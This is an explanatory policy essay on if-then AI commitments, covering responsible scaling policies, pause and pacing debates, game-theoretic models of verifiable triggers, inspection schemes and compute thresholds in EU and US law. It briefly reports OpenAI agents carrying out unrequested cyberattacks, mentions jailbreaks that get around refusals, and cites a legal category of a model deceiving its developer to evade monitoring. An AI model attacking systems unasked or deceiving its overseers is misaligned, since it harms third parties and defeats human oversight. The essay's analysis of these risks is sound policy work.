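# Publicly checkable indicators as triggers for conditional AI commitments and agreements

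## What an if-then commitment is, and what its trigger has to do

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule about artificial intelligence (AI) that takes effect only once a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. A company can make one for itself, a legislature can impose one on companies by law, and states can agree to one by treaty. Developers have to do little until the trigger is met. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote in 2024 that in the meantime they would need to have a plan and regularly test whether their models meet the condition.

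Holden Karnofsky described the general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. He thought this could be a compromise, because people who expect dangerous models soon would expect the mitigations to be required soon, while people who think the danger is remote would expect developers to have to do little beyond testing. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and wrote the paper at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies concerned, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI through his spouse.

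### The weapons example

Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the skill to make one, and fewer still would want to. A model that could advise as an expert would, answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress, would make that skill available to anyone who could use the model.

Karnofsky's rule starts from what he calls a tripwire capability, in this case a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he suggests a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.

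Once a model has that capability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Both safeguards are needed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusal training altogether. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards must not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development as soon as there are signs that the tripwire is near.

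In 2024 he thought the best models probably fell well short of it. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from its models was low.

### The parts of a trigger

The indicator is the quantity or event that people watch. In the weapons example, the ideal indicator is a success rate. To measure it, researchers would give novices basic equipment, public reference works and the model, give a control group the same things without the model, and count how many in each group make and release the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Researchers can set laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model, to learn where novices get stuck. The easiest substitute is to ask the model itself questions about chemistry and biology, which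 is what most testers were doing when he wrote.

The threshold is the value at which the obligation begins, here a success rate above 10%. Each substitute test needs its own threshold, which is hard to set sensibly because these tests are easier than the real task. A model that fails a biology exam is unlikely to make a good adviser, but passing doesn't show that it would make one. Karnofsky's remedy is to build in a buffer by starting the response when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting for proof.

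The result of the test also depends on how hard the measurer tries, meaning the person or body that runs it. A model can look harmless until someone prompts it better, trains it a little further or gives it tools. If the measurer does too little of this, the trigger does not fire even though the danger is present, an error called a missed crossing. A model can also look dangerous because it memorised similar problems during training, in which case the trigger fires without the danger, which is a false alarm. A buffer reduces missed crossings but causes more false alarms.

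Even a careful measurement may not settle whether the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose that 40 novices attempt the harmless laboratory version with the model's help and 5 succeed. That rate of 12.5% is above the threshold, but with so few people the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to about 26%. Someone with authority has to decide, and that formal finding is called the determination. Under the early company policies, the company itself made the determination, though Karnofsky found that two of the policies gave the board or the wider staff some part in key decisions.

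The trigger leads to a response, in this case the two safeguards or, failing those, a halt. The response also needs a condition for lifting it, since otherwise a pause either lasts for ever or ends whenever the developer likes. In Karnofsky's rule, the developer may go ahead once the safeguards are ready. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its own policy, also allowed a model to move to a lower level of precaution if society's defences against biological or cyber attack improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available anyway. However, the company could not cite equally dangerous models from competitors as a reason to relax its precautions, since this would have invited a race to the bottom.

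### From the pause letter to the pacing debate

The March 2023 open letter that brought the subject to wide attention had no such condition. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, asked developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable, for six months. The signatories wanted the pause to begin at once and to be public and verifiable. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* stressed that other AI research, and systems already on the market, could continue. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). The six months passed without a pause.

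The conditional alternative appeared that same month. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, had been advising companies on what it called responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed five components: limits (the observations that would indicate it was unsafe to continue), protections, evaluation, response, and accountability, which included ways for outsiders to verify that the company was keeping its commitments. METR hoped to attract both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. It expected that voluntary policies would not be enough to contain the risk, and it conceded that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early warnings without constant false alarms.

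Anthropic's policy had taken effect a week earlier, on 19 September. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and promised to pause whenever it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safeguards for their level. One threshold was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that tested for early signs that a model could replicate itself without human help.

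OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks. At a summit of governments in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China, agreed to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records that they also agreed, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024) reports that 27 nations committed in a parallel agreement to work on shared thresholds. California later put part of the scheme into law. SB 53 of September 2025, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, including how they define and assess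 their thresholds, and to comply with it.

In February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a policy, dropped its central promise, a commitment to pause. Sophie Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by then. Anthropic's main reason, they write, was that a company that slows down alone falls behind while less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic had also found its thresholds far more ambiguous in practice than it had expected.

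Seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. His reasons were that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out unrequested cyberattacks in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. The first step of his plan was to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, and he called this the key to verifying any pacing commitment.

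In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while still rejecting a stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment first (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company can therefore choose to slow down without an outside trigger, but rivals and governments cannot plan around such a choice as they could around a rule.

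Some people think that making action conditional on a trigger means waiting too long. Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Others would hold off on rules until the science of AI risk is better. Karnofsky, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), objected to both positions because mature risk management could take decades, which is a long time to hold back the technology or leave it without rules. He preferred rough commitments that companies revise as they learn. His objection is weaker against Lifland, who wants years of delay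 in order to reduce the risk.

### What a trigger can watch

Drafters can choose from three kinds of indicator: the computing that goes into a model, what the model can do, and how widely people use it.

The earliest thing a trigger can measure is the computing used to train a model. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts text well, using an enormous body of writing. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the developer strengthens whatever led to good answers. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* noted in 2025 that all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California's SB 53 uses it to define the frontier, the leading edge of the field.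 Under the law, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. In the weapons example, a computing trigger would require the two safeguards for every model above a set amount, whether or not anyone had shown that it could help a novice. Developers would know in advance whether a model needed the safeguards, but the trigger would also impose needless safeguards on some harmless large models and miss a dangerous small one.

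Capability triggers rely on tests instead. The most common kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025 and has risen much further since. The trial with 40 novices is also a capability test. It is slower and more expensive than a benchmark, but much closer to the danger that the rule addresses.

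Deployment indicators include the number of users, revenue and the share of a company's own research that AI carries out. In the weapons example, the number of people who can use the model matters because each of them gains an adviser. Those people may include the developer's staff before any customer has access, so a trigger that counts only customers would miss a model used only internally. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and it covers internal use separately. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, which the state keeps confidential. METR had gone further in 2023, arguing that a developer unable to stop a model from helping with bioweapons should not deploy it even internally.

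An incident can also trigger a rule. In the weapons example, the incident would be an attack or foiled plot in which investigators found that a model had given real help. Few people would dispute such evidence, but Transformer objected that ideally it will never exist, and that if legislation then takes another two years, the rules may come too late. An incident need not be a disaster, however. California's list of reportable incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Karnofsky accepts that for harms that build up through many small events, noticing and reacting may work better than committing in advance.

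A drafter can state any of these conditions precisely and still leave it unclear who can tell that it holds. In the weapons example, the developer has the model, arranges the tests, sees the results first and bears the consequences of a positive finding. Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's own account that, under its old policy, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with a preference for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". A rival company or a foreign government that has promised to act when the trigger fires would also want to know who, apart from the developer, can see that the condition holds.

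## Why the trigger may need to be something outsiders can observe

A developer can break an if-then commitment by declaring that a model has crossed the threshold and then failing to provide the safeguards, or by never declaring the crossing. Outsiders have a fair chance of noticing missing safeguards in a product they can use, but they can notice an undeclared crossing only if they can see the indicator themselves. This is the main argument for a publicly checkable trigger, which people outside the company or state concerned can confirm without relying on its word.

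A company has little reason to keep a promise it wants to break if it expects nobody to notice. In 2024 Transformer pointed to reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI and concluded that companies under competitive pressure ignore their promises unless someone enforces them. When a test result is ambiguous, even a company acting in good faith can be swayed by what it would lose by declaring that the trigger had been met. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down.

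Even a company that intends to keep its promise may not want to be the only one keeping it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. They said competitive pressure kept any company from slowing alone. Anthropic had given much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties do better if both hold back than if both race, but each gains by racing whatever the other does.

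In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. *Coordinated Pausing* discusses how developers could use model evaluations to coordinate, so that they all pause when one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous model. For that to work, the others have to learn of the discovery and believe it.

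Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, dismissed Anthropic's offer to pause as an option the company did not actually plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a company that promises to slow down once it is sure of its rivals, but never says what would make it sure, can always reply that it isn't sure yet. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks what AI companies have promised, recommends that a company willing to act only alongside others commit to act if it gets assurance about them, and explain how it could get that assurance.

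*America First*, an essay on pacing, argues that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down without China's cooperation. If the lead is that large, the US government would not need to monitor Chinese laboratories, though it would still need to monitor American ones. The size of the lead and how long it would last are in dispute. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap.

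Courts and voters can act only on what someone can show them. A judge cannot order a company to stop just because its rivals are privately sure it has crossed a threshold, and voters cannot punish a government for ignoring a warning they never heard about.

### Observable and verifiable

Economists who study contracts call something observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if a court or another outside enforcer can establish it. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper on the Nobel prize for Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, explains the distinction. In the standard problem, an employer cannot see how hard a manager works, so the contract ties pay to something both observable and verifiable, such as the share price. Even where the employer can see the work, a court may be unable to establish what the manager did.

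The same gap can exist between AI companies. Suppose engineers at two rival companies share former colleagues and can tell from each other's products roughly how strong the unreleased models are. Both companies may know that one of them has passed an agreed threshold, but if the evidence is gossip and informed guesswork, neither could prove it to a judge.

In theory, a contract can sometimes work even when the enforcer cannot observe the trigger. In an arrangement called a message game, each party reports what it saw to the enforcer, under rules that make honest reporting the best choice for both. Hart and John Moore objected that the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate later, and showed that this can undo the benefit. AI companies could easily face this problem, because once the trigger is met, all of them might prefer to waive the penalty. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences judged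 the theoretical debate unsettled, but observed that real contracts do not use these sophisticated mechanisms.

Real contracts often specify who decides but not what that person must do. In the debt contract that Hart and Moore analysed, an entrepreneur can divert a project's returns, and the investor cannot prove it. The contract therefore sets a fixed schedule of payments. The entrepreneur runs the project while the payments arrive, and the investor may seize the assets if one is missed. A missed payment is easy to prove, though only loosely connected to what the investor worries about. An AI law could copy this design by transferring the decision about a model to a regulator after an easily proved event, such as a very large training run. Nobody would then have to prove in court that the model is dangerous.

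### Cooperation on an imperfect signal

Rival states usually have no court that can enforce a bargain between them, so each side relies on the other's fear of retaliation. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), the classic analysis of how this works when nobody can see exactly what the others are doing, models a cartel whose firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. The firms can't see how much the others produce, but they can all see the market price, which falls either when someone overproduces or when demand is weak.

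The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each produces its restricted share. When the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces gains immediately but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger, which would cost every firm its cartel profits for a while. The agreement holds when the expected loss from producing a little more is at least as large as the gain.

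In this model nobody cheats, but price wars still happen whenever demand is weak enough. The firms know that weak demand caused the low price, but they still have to go through with the price war. If they excused the low price, they could overproduce without risk, and the restraint would collapse. Green and Porter thought the American railway cartel of the 1880s fitted the model well. With figures close to Porter's estimates for that cartel, a price war would break out about once a year and last ten weeks.

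An agreement to hold back AI development would have the same difficulty with false alarms. Governments would have to carry out the agreed response even when they privately believed nobody had cheated. That would be hard to defend at home, and the response might be dangerous if it meant resuming the AI race.

The rule can be simple. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that some of the best symmetric agreements in this model only ever use two levels of output. The AI equivalent would be one level of effort for normal times and another for after an alarm.

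Green and Porter needed some strong assumptions. The industry is stable, so the firms know what to expect of one another. They choose only their output, so they cannot single out a suspected cheater and must punish everyone. The signal is imperfect, since with a perfect one the punishment would never happen. All the firms see the same signal, which allows them to agree on whether they are in a normal period or a price war. This last assumption matters most for AI, because if each developer relied on its own private intelligence, one could believe the agreement had ended while another was still holding back.

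### Two developers

A small example shows how accurate the indicator has to be. Two developers have agreed not to train past a threshold. In each round, each gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both cross the threshold. If only one crosses, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An indicator that both can see fires with probability *d* after a round in which one of them crossed, so it misses a crossing with probability 1 − *d*. After a round in which both complied, it gives a false alarm with probability *a*. Once the indicator fires, both cross the threshold in every later round.

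Let w be the weight that a developer puts on the next round, so that with w = 0.8 a payoff next round counts for 80% of the same payoff now. Racing for ever is worth R = 1/(1 − w). The value C of an intact agreement is this round's 3 plus the weighted value of what follows:

C = 3 + w[(1 − a)C + aR]

A developer that cheats once and then goes back to complying gets

5 + w[(1 − d)C + dR]

Holding back is stable if cheating pays no better, which simplifies to

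w(d − a)(C − R) ≥ 2

The 2 on the right is the immediate gain from cheating. On the left is the extra risk of setting off the indicator, multiplied by what the developer would lose. Since R = 1 + wR, subtracting R from both sides of the equation for C gives C − R = 2/(1 − w(1 − a)). Putting this into the condition gives

w ≥ 1/(1 + d − 2a)

| Chance of firing after cheating (d) | Chance of a false alarm (a) | Lowest weight at which holding back is stable |
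|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | none below 1 |

With a perfect indicator, developers hold back even if they value the next round only half as much as the present one. An indicator that catches half of all cheating and gives a false alarm in a tenth of rounds still works for fairly patient developers. If it catches only a fifth of cheating, with the same false alarm rate, developers hold back only if they value the next round as much as the present one.

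With these payoffs, the indicator must be more than twice as likely to fire after cheating as after compliance. False alarms count double because they narrow the difference in risk between cheating and complying, and also make the agreement less valuable, since it will probably end by accident before long.

Racing forever is a harsher punishment than the developers need. If they put a weight of 0.9 on the next round, and the indicator has the error rates in the table's third row, a false alarm ends the agreement after ten rounds on average, and their weighted average payoff is about 2.05 a round. If they instead race for only five rounds and then resume holding back, as the firms in Green and Porter's model do, a developer still doesn't gain by cheating, and the average payoff rises to about 2.46.

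The example favors the agreement in several ways, one of which is that it has few developers. Suppose there are five, each with its own indicator with the same error rates, and any alarm sends everyone back to racing. At least one indicator fires in about 41% of rounds when everyone complies and about 67% when one developer cheats. Cheating therefore makes an alarm less than twice as likely, so the agreement fails if the payoffs are the same. The developers could repair it by punishing only the one whose indicator fired, which a cartel watching a single price cannot do.

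The payoff of 5 may also be far too low. If one round of cheating brought 10, the required weight would be about 0.78 with a perfect indicator and about 0.99 with the imperfect one. If one round brought a lead that nobody could close, later punishment would not deter the cheater, so the indicator would have to fire before the lead became decisive. Anthropic's remark about inheriting the lead therefore seriously weakens the case for voluntary agreements.

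The developers in the example also know each other's payoffs. A real developer might privately discover a training method that makes cheating much more profitable, and its rivals would keep trusting an agreement that no longer restrained it.

### When the easiest thing to check says little about danger

The most serious objection to requiring an observable trigger is that it may push drafters towards the wrong indicator. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a data centre holds far more easily than they can find out whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.

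In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied incentives for jobs in which only some of the work can be measured. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) illustrates their result with a teacher who can work on raising test scores or on encouraging creativity. A school that ties pay closely to test scores draws effort away from creativity, which it cannot measure, so it may do better with weaker incentives. Similarly, a developer whose obligations depend only on chips has a reason to find other routes to the same capability.

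Holmström's informativeness principle also helps in choosing what to watch. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, it holds that a contract should use an additional signal only if that signal reveals something about the hidden action that the existing signals do not. A measure unrelated to both the action and the noise in the other measures is useless, however easy it is to see. A signal that only helps to explain the noise can still be useful, as when a company compares its manager's results with those of other firms in the industry. Similarly, a jump in one developer's electricity use would be more suspicious if its competitors' use had stayed flat.

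The two-developer example allows for this objection, because an indicator that is only loosely connected with the danger has a low d, a high a or both. The indicator in the table's last row supports no agreement, even though both developers can see it. However, an accurate measurement that stays inside one company does not restrain its rival unless the rival has some reason to believe what the company reports. Drafters may therefore have to accept a somewhat less accurate measure that others can confirm, or use an easily seen measure to start a closer inspection.

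### Who has to be able to check

Another objection is that the public may not need to see the evidence if inspectors can. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) makes this case for the United States and China. Each country would send inspectors into the other's frontier AI companies, with physical access to the sites and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. According to the article, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so inspectors could mostly use existing records. They could enforce limits that would be very hard to check from outside, such as a ban on AI systems carrying out AI research on their own.

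Inspectors would learn companies' trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal these through bribery or hacking, so inspection would add less risk than it seems. It cites as a precedent the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But a warhead count reveals much less than a company's code does, and the article concedes that the plan depends on political will. Inspectors would also need outside information to find hidden projects, because they can examine only the companies they know about. The article proposes comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the computing power each side declares, and checking satellite images and electricity use as an extra precaution.

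Inspection may be enough to hold two states to an agreement, and it can cover indicators that the public cannot check. Who must be able to check a trigger depends on who is supposed to act when it fires.

To press for action, voters, journalists and small countries need a trigger that anyone can check, such as the performance of a model on sale to the public or a building visible in commercial satellite images. Few indicators are this public, and those that are tend to cover released models and large buildings. They would miss a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally.

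A bargain between competitors requires only that they can check each other. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, written by a group that builds verification tools, gives examples of what one side might want to confirm about the other, such as that certain chips are running finished models and not training new ones, or that training follows agreed code and data. A tool that confirmed one such claim and revealed nothing else would let both sides avoid the exposure of a full inspection. But the public would learn only what the competitors chose to tell it, and they might agree to overlook that the trigger had been met if this embarrassed them both.

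A trigger that only a regulator can check may be good enough for a domestic law, because the regulator can demand records, keep them confidential and impose penalties. But the regulator must be able to examine the evidence itself. California receives confidential summaries of internal risk from large developers, but these are the developers' own accounts, and receiving them is not an independent check. A foreign government has little reason to rely on another country's regulator, particularly if the companies concerned are important to the regulator's home economy.

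An appointed inspector can see the most but may have the least power to act on what they find. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators he proposes to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors report to an authority that can act on their findings, but an evaluator working under a voluntary arrangement may be able to report only to the company and the public, and confidentiality terms can prevent public reporting.

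An inspector can still solve the problem that contract theory identifies. A court may be unable to establish that a model could guide a novice through making a weapon, but it can easily establish that a named inspector signed a statement saying so. If the rule makes the signed statement the trigger, a court can verify that the trigger has been met even though only a few people can observe what the model can do. Everyone else then has to trust the inspector, so it matters a great deal who appoints and pays them and whether the developer can dismiss them.

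## Training compute as a legal threshold

Most lawmakers who have set a legal trigger for AI duties have chosen training compute, which means they do not have to agree on what a finished model can do.

### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight (or parameter), a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens,

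C ≈ 6 × P × D

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that it released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training compute was

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ used in American laws. The same model would have crossed the European threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the American one after about 41 trillion.

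The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so using the total parameter count overestimates their training compute. A bigger model also does not always take more compute to train. The European Commission (2025) lists a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and one with 3.8 billion that took 7.5 × 10²², because the smaller model was trained on eleven times as much text.

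The Commission's guidelines also allow a developer to estimate training compute from its hardware use. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieved half of that speed, the total was about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. At that speed, training Llama 3.1 405B would take 16,000 of these chips about eight weeks.

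Developers may use either method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 9 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold, after using 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over it.

Deciding which computing to count is harder than adding it up. The Commission generally requires developers to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer uses another model to generate 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100, unless the data are public. It may leave out the computing used for failed experiments, for safety tests, and for training any other model that served as a teacher or judge.

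### The lines in the laws

| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment and mitigation, cybersecurity |
| US executive order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | A public report on each new model, incident reports |
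| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California, plus a filing by large developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Much the same as California, plus audits of large developers |

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the classification. The Commission can also give a model below the threshold the same classification, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to the Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July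 2026, the Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, along with a model's capabilities, to decide which models count as general-purpose. A model above this threshold normally counts if it can generate language, and its developer then has lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation. But a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does not count if it can only transcribe speech.

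In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and set a second threshold for data centres at a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. A later Trump order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and contains no numerical threshold, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains. The order leaves the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency.

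Three states kept the training-compute threshold from President Biden's executive order. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a report on matters such as a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions before deploying the model. Companies with high revenue have further duties.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's definition almost word for word. It also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file naming its owners and contacts. Illinois adopted the same threshold in July 2026 in the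 Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*.

In the three states, crossing 10²⁶ operations triggers duties to publish, report and, for the largest companies, write and follow a safety framework. None of the states requires a developer to stop training at that point.

In July 2026, Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above the higher threshold of 10²⁶, and cited unnamed analysts who expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those forecasts are roughly right and the threshold stays the same, a law meant for frontier models will soon cover many that are well behind the frontier.

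### Why lawmakers chose compute

According to the AI Act's preamble, developers can know before they finish training a model whether it will cross the compute threshold, because training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing in advance. A capability test has to wait until there is a model to test, and by then the developer's staff may already be using it.

Training compute is also a single number. The Commission considered it infeasible to list every capability that would make a model general-purpose, so it chose compute as an "imperfect proxy" that developers can estimate fairly easily. California's reviewers must also look for definitions that are simple and that a developer can apply before training. Compute meets both criteria well, but it is less suited to the state's preference for definitions that outsiders can verify.

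Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. In early 2025 the European Commission estimated that a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost tens of millions of dollars or euros. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 56 million hours on an H100 at half its peak speed. At $2 an hour, that is about $110 million for the chips alone. A fixed threshold protects smaller developers less as computing gets cheaper.

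A compute threshold would be of little use if compute had no connection with danger. Researchers found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its developer adds computing and data, a pattern described by scaling laws. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that these laws allowed regulators to roughly predict what the next model would be able to do, and to find the companies building it by following scarce chips and electricity.

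### How capability drifted away from compute

When the EU drafted its law, pretraining accounted for an estimated 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a more capable model. The estimate comes from a 2025 article that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. The article identified three ways the link between compute and capability had weakened. Google DeepMind is subject to these laws, so it has an interest in how they change, but most of the evidence concerns other companies' models.

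The first problem is that some operations add much more capability than others. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believed OpenAI had built from GPT-4o by adding reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as the original pretraining. Some of the gain came from o1 using more compute to answer each question, so the comparison overstates the effect of the training alone.

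R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a cleaner case because its developers measured the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning stage used about a fifth as much computing as pretraining.

The American state laws count reinforcement learning, but they give its operations the same weight as pretraining operations. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 1.6 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning would not be covered, because the total is 9.6 × 10²⁵. A model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and no other training would be covered, although it would probably be much worse at reasoning.

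The same problem affects a European rule about companies that modify someone else's model. A modification normally counts as significant, making the company responsible for the result, if it uses more than a third of the original training compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's would fall below that threshold.

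The second problem Epoch AI identifies is that the totals leave out some computing. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the computing. The European rules don't count the teacher's training towards the student's total. They also leave out the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning and strongly affect what it learns.

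Thresholds can also miss the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that other models write for training, though this gap is smaller. The EU counts that compute if the data isn't public, but the 2023 executive order did not count it. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining.

The original New York State Senate bill covered any model that a developer made by distilling a frontier model. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a version that covered such models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. The 2026 amendment, which brought the law into line with California's, dropped the clause. A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because it trained the original model, but it need not publish a report on the distilled one. A company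 that distils a rival's model might not be covered at all.

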